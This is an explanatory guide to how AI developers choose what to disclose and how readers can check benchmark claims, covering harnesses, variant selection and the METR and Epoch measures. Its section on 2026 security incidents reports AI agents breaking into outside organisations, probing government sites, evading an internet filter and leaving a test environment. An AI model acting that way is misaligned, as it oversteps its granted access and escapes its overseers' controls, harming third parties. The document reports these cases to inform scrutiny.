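A company with verifiable results can also choose to publish only the moderate ones. Smith summarises a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which a third party may harm the company, and is more likely to do so after good news. In some outcomes of the model, the company hides low results from investors and high results from the third party. An AI company doing the same would publish scores that are high enough to impress customers but too low to trigger a safety rule. A missing result on a dangerous capability could therefore be unusually high, so readers can't safely assume that silence means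 a poor score.

### Motives for publishing and for withholding

Most of the motives that affect a frontier developer can encourage it to publish one fact and withhold another.

| Motive | Facts it encourages the company to publish | Facts it encourages the company to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money | High scores, new customers, signs of fast progress | Failed training runs, high costs, delays |
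| Hiring | Ambitious research and attractive results | Projects that went nowhere |
| Avoiding thresholds and rules | Evidence that safeguards work | Results close to or above a danger threshold |
| Guarding methods from rivals | Results that show a lead without explaining it | Training data, computing power, release plans |
| Preventing misuse | General warnings about a danger | Instructions, weak points in security |
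| Protecting reputation and limiting lawsuits | Bad news that others are likely to reveal anyway | Records that could help someone suing the company |

The need for money affects timing as well as content. *Not Only What But also When* models managers who can choose when to publish, and predicts that they will make voluntary disclosures earlier if they care more about the short-term share price, for instance because they are about to issue shares. A company about to sell shares can finish the flattering analysis first and leave the unflattering one until after the sale, without inventing anything.

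Companies also disclose research to attract researchers, who want to know which developer has the more interesting work. But a paper that attracts recruits may also explain a method to competitors. Smith suggests asking whether good news for the company is also good news for its rivals. A high score may discourage a competitor, which gives the company another reason to publish it. Evidence that a line of research is promising would encourage competitors to spend more on it, so the company has a reason to withhold it.

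Belfield describes several commercial reasons for secrecy before training. The start and end dates of training could reveal when a product will appear, and the amount of computing power could reveal costs and likely performance. Developers also guard their datasets because they may have paid for data that nobody else has. Some critics allege that developers also fear lawsuits, since a full description might show that they had copied copyrighted material. Both reasons can apply to the same dataset, and a company can cite competition without mentioning the legal risk.

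The commercial motive shows in how listed companies report on AI. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,856 filings about AI that 1,741 companies made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission between November 2022 and September 2025. These were 8-K forms, which companies use to announce important events between regular reports. Of the 7,440 filings with enough text to classify, the language model GPT-5 nano labelled 66.6% positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. Most filings dealt with commercial matters such as licensing and partnerships, and safety rarely came up.

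Strauss and colleagues describe about two thirds of the filings as "overwhelmingly positive", but their labels record only whether a filing was positive, not how positive it was. Readers would also need the same figures for filings on other subjects to judge whether companies are more positive about AI. The largest technology companies made up a tiny part of the sample, with 14 filings from Amazon and 12 from Meta, and it excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private. The study is therefore decent evidence about how American companies in general announce AI news, but weak evidence about frontier developers.

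The team that produced it also campaigns for stronger disclosure rules. A companion article, *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025), criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for telling the public less about their finances and operations than listed companies do. Anthropic's prospectus has since narrowed that gap, because the company had to describe its business to potential shareholders.

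### Telling a security reason from a convenient one

Withholding some information protects the public. A report explaining how a model helped design a pathogen could teach someone to do it, and a detailed account of a developer's defences could help a thief steal the model. But "security" is also an easy excuse for withholding something embarrassing, and outsiders can't check the claim without seeing what was withheld.

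When a company says a finding is too dangerous to publish, readers can ask who else has seen it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Belfield points out that they also promised to share more detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments. A company that has shown the finding to a competent government body has acted consistently with its stated reason. If it has shown the finding to nobody, readers have grounds for doubt. Sharing doesn't prove that the stated reason is the real one, though, because a company might give a government only part of the record.

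The level of detail a company withholds is another clue to whether its secrecy is justified. Belfield suggests that a developer could announce publicly whether its security meets its own commitments and give the details to its government. An attacker would learn little from the announcement. Anthropic reported that its biological-weapons filters had been off for nearly a year on some platforms, and gave the number of exchanges, without publishing anything that would help make a weapon. When a company refuses to give even the date of an incident or the number of people affected, it should be able to explain how those facts would help an attacker.

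Companies sometimes withhold information that outsiders can already find. Belfield considers the argument that revealing a training cluster's location would invite attacks, but notes that very large clusters are increasingly obvious and that satellite images can show their power supply. Security reasons can also expire. A company has good reason to hide a software flaw until it has fixed it, but much less reason a year later. Readers can also check whether a company is consistent. If it publishes reassuring results on biological risks but withholds worrying ones as too sensitive, the sensitivity of the subject alone can't explain the difference.

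An outside auditor can examine withheld material without making it public. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) presents audits as a compromise between secrecy, which protects technology but prevents scrutiny, and full publication, which allows scrutiny but exposes the technology. The auditor should tell readers what kinds of material are missing and whether the conclusions depend on them, as METR did for Anthropic's redactions.

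### Controlling which evidence exists

The economic models take as given whether a company has a result. A real company can decide not to run the test. It can then truthfully say that it has no evidence of a problem, and no rule about publishing results will reveal any problem the test would have found.

Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a paper for a 2025 workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes four types of practice that can hide risks, drawn from the history of industries such as tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals. Information generation covers influencing which research takes place and how. Information visibility covers controlling who sees the findings, both inside and outside the company. Perceived credibility covers trying to shape how far people trust evidence of risk. Information acknowledgment covers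 avoiding or limiting recognition that a risk exists.

A company that surveyed its staff with coarse questions would limit the generation of information, even if it published every answer. Letting only a few outsiders read a full risk report would limit its visibility. A company that attacked a critic's qualifications without addressing the critic's data would be trying to reduce the critic's credibility, and one that described a repeated failure as an isolated glitch would be limiting acknowledgment. None of these acts proves bad faith by itself, since surveys can be poor by accident and some critics are unqualified. Ezell and Bucknall argue that AI companies may have incentives to behave as those older industries did, which is a reason to look for such behaviour but not evidence that it has happened.

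Their seven groups of remedies include protecting whistleblowers, moving risk assessments outside the company and limiting confidentiality. They also suggest requiring companies to run experiments, because a company can't pretend to have no result if everyone knows it had to run the test.

### The security incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers had the kind of bad news that these models predict a company would prefer to hide. The dates for OpenAI come from its August technical report on the Hugging Face break-in and from September stories by the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India. In July Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's first three intrusions, and in September Reuters reported a fourth. Holz's editorial in *Science* is the source for Meta. Where the exact day of discovery is unclear, the table gives the range of possible dates.

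| Company and event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July | Attack disclosed 16 July; OpenAI's technical report followed in August | Hugging Face, the victim |
| OpenAI: agents probed US government websites during the summer | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |
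| OpenAI: an agent in training evaded an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, 20 September | 20–25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: models breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April | Between April and 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: a fourth hacking incident | By about 9 September | About 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: biological-weapons filters off on human feedback platforms, May 2025 to April 2026 | By August 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic |
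| Meta: a research model left its test environment and compromised another organisation's systems | By August 2026 | By August 2026 | Meta |

Google was not among the companies Holz named. A reader can't tell from that whether Google had no such incident, had one and didn't notice, or noticed one and didn't disclose it. This is the same problem Dye described, applied to an incident instead of a test result.

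A long delay before disclosure doesn't necessarily mean a company withheld information, because it may not have discovered the incident until later. More than three months could have passed between Anthropic's earliest intrusion in April and its announcement on 30 July. Anthropic may have been slow to detect the intrusions and reported them soon after finding them in late July, or it may have found them in May and withheld them for two months. Outsiders have to rely largely on the company for the date of discovery, which is the most important column in the table and the hardest to check. The Hugging Face case is clearer because the victim published its own account, three days after the attack ended and four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

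The companies can fairly object to treating this table as a list of cover-ups, because they made several of the disclosures voluntarily and against their own interest, risking bad headlines, investigations and new rules. Perhaps the best example is Anthropic's filter lapse, which the company reported even though it happened on platforms the public couldn't see.

Self-interest can explain some of this candour. Smith notes that managers may reveal bad news to build a reputation for honesty, or because they fear lawsuits if they reveal it late. A company that has broken into someone else's computers must also expect that the victim will notice and may speak first, as Hugging Face did. Anthropic disclosed its intrusions two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when it may have seemed less damaging to admit a problem that another organisation had already made public. News that a model broke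 into three organisations might also impress some investors.

Even so, if the public punishes every admission, companies will probably make fewer of them. Ranking the companies by the number of incidents in the table would also be unfair, because a company that searches its transcripts as thoroughly as Anthropic did will probably report more incidents than one that has barely looked.

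## How to check a company's own claims about its models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that announced the company's new flagship model on 3 September 2026, contains a table of 40 test results. Every figure in such a table can be correct and still mislead a reader who compares it with the wrong number. One of Astra's scores was 99.9%, but it got 62.7% on the same benchmark with a different harness, the software around the model. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know who ran the test, which tasks and harness they used, how much reasoning and how many attempts the model used, and what counted as success. It then helps to check which rivals and results the company left out.

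### Who ran the test, and on which model

Developers usually test their own models. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Claude Fable 5.1 itself and generally took rivals' scores from their own publications or from public leaderboards, according to its *System Card* (2026). The quickest way to check a developer's score is to find someone else's result on the same benchmark. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of tasks that a law firm partner might give an associate, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 met every grading criterion on 19.1% of 1,235 public tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis got 16.7% on a separate set of 120 tasks. With only 120 tasks, chance alone could produce a gap of that size, so the outside result is mildly reassuring.

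The tested model may also differ from the one released. In December 2024 OpenAI showed its o3 model scoring just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems whose development OpenAI had funded (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, later got a lower score from the released model. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch as saying that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on its own benchmark before the release, said that the public version was a different model and that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested.

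Companies sometimes change a score after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that five metrics had changed within hours. In an internal test, the rate at which Astra hallucinated, or made things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The FrontierMath score that OpenAI listed for Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83% by the next day. OpenAI's page now lists 87.8% again. Other changes favoured Anthropic, whose models gained one to two points on a healthcare test.

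OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. An engineer at Snorkel AI agreed that late changes are normal, but wanted companies to say what they had changed. Anthropic did so for an earlier model. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 opens with a dated list of corrections, in which Anthropic admitted that it had wrongly described how it graded one test. Anyone who relies on a company's score should save a dated copy of the page.

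### Which version of the tasks

Benchmarks change too. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 computer tasks for AI agents, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and react to a new message that arrives halfway through.

OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra on this benchmark, and Anthropic reported 77.9% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did not necessarily do better, because the companies used different tasks. OpenAI used the offline set of 82 tasks, which leaves out those that need internet access, according to *RSIAgent* (2026). Anthropic used the August release with the benchmark authors' later corrections, plus fixes that Anthropic had reported to them.

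Claude Opus 5 has a score under both arrangements, which gives an idea of how much they matter. The benchmark's developers measured 70.2% on the offline set, and Anthropic measured 75.4% in its own test. Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points on the offline set, less than half the difference between Opus 5's two scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, also has two scores, 62.6% from its launch (listed in Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*) and 65.7% from OpenAI's Astra announcement. Comparing Astra's score with the older figure would overstate the progress by about three points.

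### Which harness

Astra's 99.9% was on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games from ARC Prize. A model gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It loses marks if it uses many more moves than people do. ARC Prize keeps some of the games private so that developers can't train on them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features the model's developer designed to manage long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

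OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why the harness makes such a difference. OpenAI's models think privately before each move. The official harness discarded that thinking after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the record of the game grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

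OpenAI has a reasonable case for testing Astra with its own settings, because its products use them and any customer can turn them on. The resulting adapter score is also more useful to a business deciding whether to buy Astra. But OpenAI's Astra announcement printed that score, 99.9%, next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the news site The Next Web (TNW), points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. It also admits that TNW had published the mismatched pair without a warning. The same row of results gave Claude Opus 5 30.2%. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, so much of the apparent gap between the companies' models may come from software.

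Astra is still a very large improvement over Sol, scoring eight times as high with the same standard harness. ARC Prize called the result a step change but said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

### How much effort and how many attempts

Many models now have an effort setting, which controls how long they think before answering. ARC Prize published Astra's results at all six settings:

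| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra's score at its worst effort setting was less than a third of its best score. With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference. The table may also explain one of the changes that Forlini noticed. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter at maximum effort. The published figure matches the adapter at high effort. OpenAI states below the table that each score is "the maximum at any effort", so customers who keep to one setting should expect somewhat lower scores.

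Limits on a test can also change how models compare. OpenAI built a test of hacking skill from software flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% when the test stopped it after 300 turns, or 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's score was therefore either about seven times Sol's or a little over three times Sol's, depending on which Sol result is used.

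The number of attempts matters most when nobody can check the answers. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure is useful to someone who can recognise the right answer among four, but for anyone else even the single-attempt score may be too generous. Anthropic reported that on Toolathlon, a test of office tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 80.6% of the tasks on an average attempt, 87.0% in at least one of three attempts, and only 73.1% in all three. The last figure is the most relevant to a company that wants to leave the agent unsupervised.

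### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. This inflates the score even if the versions are equally good, because every measurement contains some luck and the developer picks the luckiest. If the random errors follow a bell curve, the expected result is:

Expected published score = true score + c × σ

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the error in one measurement, which is roughly its typical size, and c depends on the number of variants, N:

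| Variants tested (N) | c |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Suppose a model's true score is 70% and each test has a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer that tests ten equally good variants and publishes the best score should expect to report about 73%, and one that tests 27 should expect about 74%. Each extra variant inflates the score by less than the one before. If a developer instead runs the test five times and reports the average, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, the result has no upward bias and its standard deviation falls from 2 points to about 0.9.

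The best-known dispute over selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website later called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several variants privately and publish only one. It identified 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models. It also identified ten from Google between January and March, but none from academic laboratories.

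To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, σ was about 11 points, and a 17-point gap between identical models is unsurprising. By the formula, choosing the best of ten identical variants would add about 17 points, and choosing the best of 27 would add about 22.

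The paper's simulations gave larger effects, but it reports them inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed scores vary, and reports negligible differences between 50 identical variants. The formula supports part of this objection, because a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, much more than luck alone produced in the experiment with identical copies. Variants could differ that much if some really were better, but then a company that releases the best one has partly earned its higher score.

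Arena replied that it would state explicitly that all companies may test variants, and that the bias from selection "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. This holds if the site counts all votes equally, because the inflation halves once a model has received as many votes since its release as it did during testing, and falls to a tenth after nine times as many. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the site promised to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. It also stressed that it published only the released model's score. That answer disappointed the software developer and blogger Willison, because a company could still secretly discard dozens of weaker results.

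Singh and colleagues disclose that they have an interest in the dispute. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of those models to voters less often than its rivals.

New votes can't correct a model's leaderboard score if voters are judging a different version from the one the public uses. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard, which puzzled users who found it worse than lower-ranked models. A likely explanation, recalled in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that the leaderboard version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one users had. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had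 "fudged" the results. By September 2025, the leaderboard's rules allowed only generally available models (LMArena, 2025).

### What counted as success

In the original OSWorld 2.0 paper, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Astra's score of 72.6% isn't directly comparable because it includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. A reader who missed this difference would conclude that AI agents had become more than three times as good in about two months.

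Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the average share of credit the agent earned per task. The full-completion score counts only tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint. An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full-completion score of zero.

The figure to compare with Astra's 72.6% is Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%. The increase is about 18 points, but OpenAI used the offline tasks, which is a further reason for caution. OpenAI did not publish Astra's rate of full completion. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic published both a partial score of 77.9% and a full completion rate of 41.7%. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts full completion, which is the better guide for an employer who wants to hand over a whole job. The partial score is better for detecting gradual improvement, because it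 includes progress on tasks that no model can finish yet.

The scoring rule can reverse a ranking. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Qwen-CUA-Max completed 21.2% of the tasks and had a partial score of 53.3%, which puts it ahead of Opus 4.8 on full completion but behind on partial score. Its lead in full completion is less than one task out of 108, so the results don't convincingly show that either model is better.

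Testers also have to decide what to do when a model refuses to answer. Safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering some questions about biology and hacking, and Anthropic's customers can choose to have a weaker model answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in a test by the testing company Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 93.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions when the weaker model filled in, and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. The lower score is closer to what a biologist will experience if their questions keep triggering the safeguards.

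### Which rivals and results are missing

The Astra table has columns for four Anthropic and Google models released shortly before Astra, but many of the cells are blank. Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, has no score in 23 of the 40 rows. OpenAI had innocent reasons for some of these gaps, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only two days earlier and, according to OpenAI, the model refuses most questions in three of the science tests. In 13 rows no rival company's model has a score, so those rows compare Astra only with OpenAI's own models.

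OpenAI published some results that were bad for Astra. Fable 5.1 leads by 65.7 to 61.2 on an index that Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, and by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. But OpenAI left Fable 5.1's score blank on Artificial Analysis's coding index, where TNW reports that Fable 5.1 leads by 70 to 67. Readers can often find a missing score in the rival's system card or on the benchmark's leaderboard, but the comparison holds only if the version, harness and scoring rule match.

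A reader can find missing tests by comparing the results table in a model's announcement with the one for the company's previous model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reported that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economically valuable work was absent. TNW reports that in separate tests by Artificial Analysis, Astra did worse than its predecessor on a benchmark weighted by economic value. That makes the omission more suspicious, but doesn't prove that OpenAI hid a bad score. A company that drops a test for a good reason, such as errors in the test, can remove the suspicion by saying so in a footnote.

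### Claims of discovery

Companies increasingly claim that their models have made discoveries. Such a claim is correct only if the result is true, the result is new, and the model deserves the credit. A reader can't check any of this by comparing harnesses.

In mathematics, outsiders can sometimes settle whether a model's result is correct. According to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, many with proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step, so anyone can download a proof and check it without trusting OpenAI. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one OpenAI claims to have proved, because the computer would accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem too. The proof must also not rest on extra assumptions.

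Specialists need to read the manuscripts that lack Lean proofs, and OpenAI has said that these results could contain errors. A reader should treat each manuscript as a claim until experts in the relevant field have gone through it. The total of 722 is therefore less informative than the number of results that have passed a machine check or an expert's reading and that mathematicians consider worthwhile.

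The Astra announcement also includes a smaller result with a clearer history. Mathematicians have known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra "helped establish" a bound of 186. OpenAI published the proof, so number theorists can check it, and named the earlier record, which made clear what was new. It also released an abridged version of the model's reasoning, but the word "helped" leaves open how much of the work people did.

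On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, Claude had existing findings to work from, and "discover" overstates what it did alone. The enzymes may well work as Anthropic described, and Claude may have contributed something useful. Readers can check a claim like this by looking for comments from scientists who already worked on the problem, and by finding out what information the model received and who did the laboratory experiments.

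### What system cards leave out

A system card should supply the details that an announcement omits. Anthropic often includes them, for example by warning that scores on OfficeQA, a test using old US Treasury documents, depend heavily on the harness. Claude Fable 5 scored 57.9% on the harder version when Databricks, which created the test, had it read the documents as images. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 67.1% when Anthropic gave it extracted text.

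Other cards leave out basic facts. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's card for Astra didn't give the number of questions in its internal hallucination test. With 100 questions, a 4.2% rate would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so luck could explain the brief change to 2%. With 2,500 questions, the standard deviation would be about 0.4 points, and luck would be a poor explanation.

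Developers say even less about how they made their models. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but its section on training data and process is less than a page. The section mentions public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models, but not how much of each was used.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks these gaps across the industry. It scores each company out of 100 on what it discloses about how it builds a model, the model itself and the model's use. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the average score had fallen to about 40, from 58 in the previous edition in May 2024. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all scored between 30 and 50. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their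 training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are accurate or its models safe. The later edition changed some of the criteria and added companies, so the fall in the average score doesn't reflect only a change in companies' behaviour.

### A checklist for company claims

1. **Tester:** Did the developer run the test, and has anyone else repeated it?
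2. **Model:** Is the tested version the one that customers can use?
3. **Tasks:** Which release or subset of the benchmark did the tester use?
4. **Harness:** Did every model in the comparison have the same tools and memory?
5. **Effort and attempts:** What were the settings and limits, and is the score an average or the best of several tries?
6. **Selection:** How many variants did the company test before it chose one to publish?
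7. **Scoring:** Does the score include partial credit, and how does it treat refusals?
8. **Rivals:** Which competitors are missing, and have they published a comparable score?
9. **Omissions:** Which tests appeared in the company's last report but not in this one?
10. **Discoveries:** Who has confirmed that the result is true and new, and what did people contribute?

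## How to read independent measurements of AI capabilities

An outside organisation that tests every company's models itself can keep the tasks, the harness and the scoring rule the same, which settles several items on that checklist. The best-known measures of this kind are METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). Each reduces many test results to one figure per model, and that figure depends on choices a reader can check.

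### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks it will give to AI models. Time Horizon 1.1, the task set it used from January 2026 until an update that November, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest take a person more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires have about five years' relevant experience on average and try to finish each task as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives one very slow person less influence. Where it has no reliable human time, an expert estimates one.

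An AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, with a harness that lets it run code. METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail and fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, x is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. The formula uses logarithms, so lengthening a task from one minute to two has the same effect on x as lengthening it from one hour to two. METR's software finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 variations on one problem counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

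Claude Opus 4.5 is a useful example. On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. These two figures determine the slope. For a success rate of 80%, x must equal ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), which is ln 4:

β × ln(289 ÷ 27) = ln 4

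β × 2.37 = 1.39

β ≈ 0.58

With the slope, a reader can work out the chance of success at any other length. For an eight-hour task, which is 480 minutes:

x = 0.58 × ln(289 ÷ 480) ≈ −0.30

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.30) ≈ 43%

The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

| Time a human needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
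| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 20 hours | 30% |

Opus 4.5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by only 1.5, so the model fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but still completes nearly a third of 20-hour ones. An employer who read "nearly five hours" as the length of job that Opus 4.5 could do dependably would greatly overestimate the model.

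The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of completing a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again therefore helps with only some of its failures.

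The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. Many people mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone, but the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. The human times are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often need less. The subject of the task matters even more. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software, partly because models have trouble seeing what is on the screen.

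### How Epoch puts different benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time. A weak model scores nearly zero on a hard one and a strong model gets nearly everything right on an easy one, so neither test can compare the two. Epoch AI's solution is to estimate the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

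Score of model m on benchmark b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts its capability about 2 units higher, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2)) is about 88%. Model B scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 2 units above model B's capability. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is about 4 units above model A's, even though the two models were not tested on the same benchmark.

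The real calculation used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because it would have had too few links to the other models. A computer adjusted all the values of C, D and α at once until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would fit the data equally well. Someone has to choose the scale's zero point and unit size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at medium effort, at 150, so 20 points is the distance between those two models. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model that scores 150 is not 15% better than one that scores 130, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C.

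In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The eight-point difference is two fifths of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. To see what eight points means in practice, a reader can use Epoch AI's chart, which shows the score Epoch AI would expect on each benchmark for a given index value.

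Equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because psychologists built the scale that way. This matters most for claims of acceleration, because a bend in the line could come from the scale rather than from faster progress.

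A single number also doesn't show what a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's models did the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into four abilities and adds human results. By its estimates, models have passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on "fluid intelligence", roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Two models with the same index value may therefore suit different jobs.

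Epoch runs some of the tests itself with a consistent setup, but takes other scores from outside sources that use different harnesses. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of these differences but does not eliminate it.

### What ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis do differently

ARC Prize's puzzle games measure only how efficiently a model learns something new, although the result depends heavily on the harness, as Astra's two scores showed.

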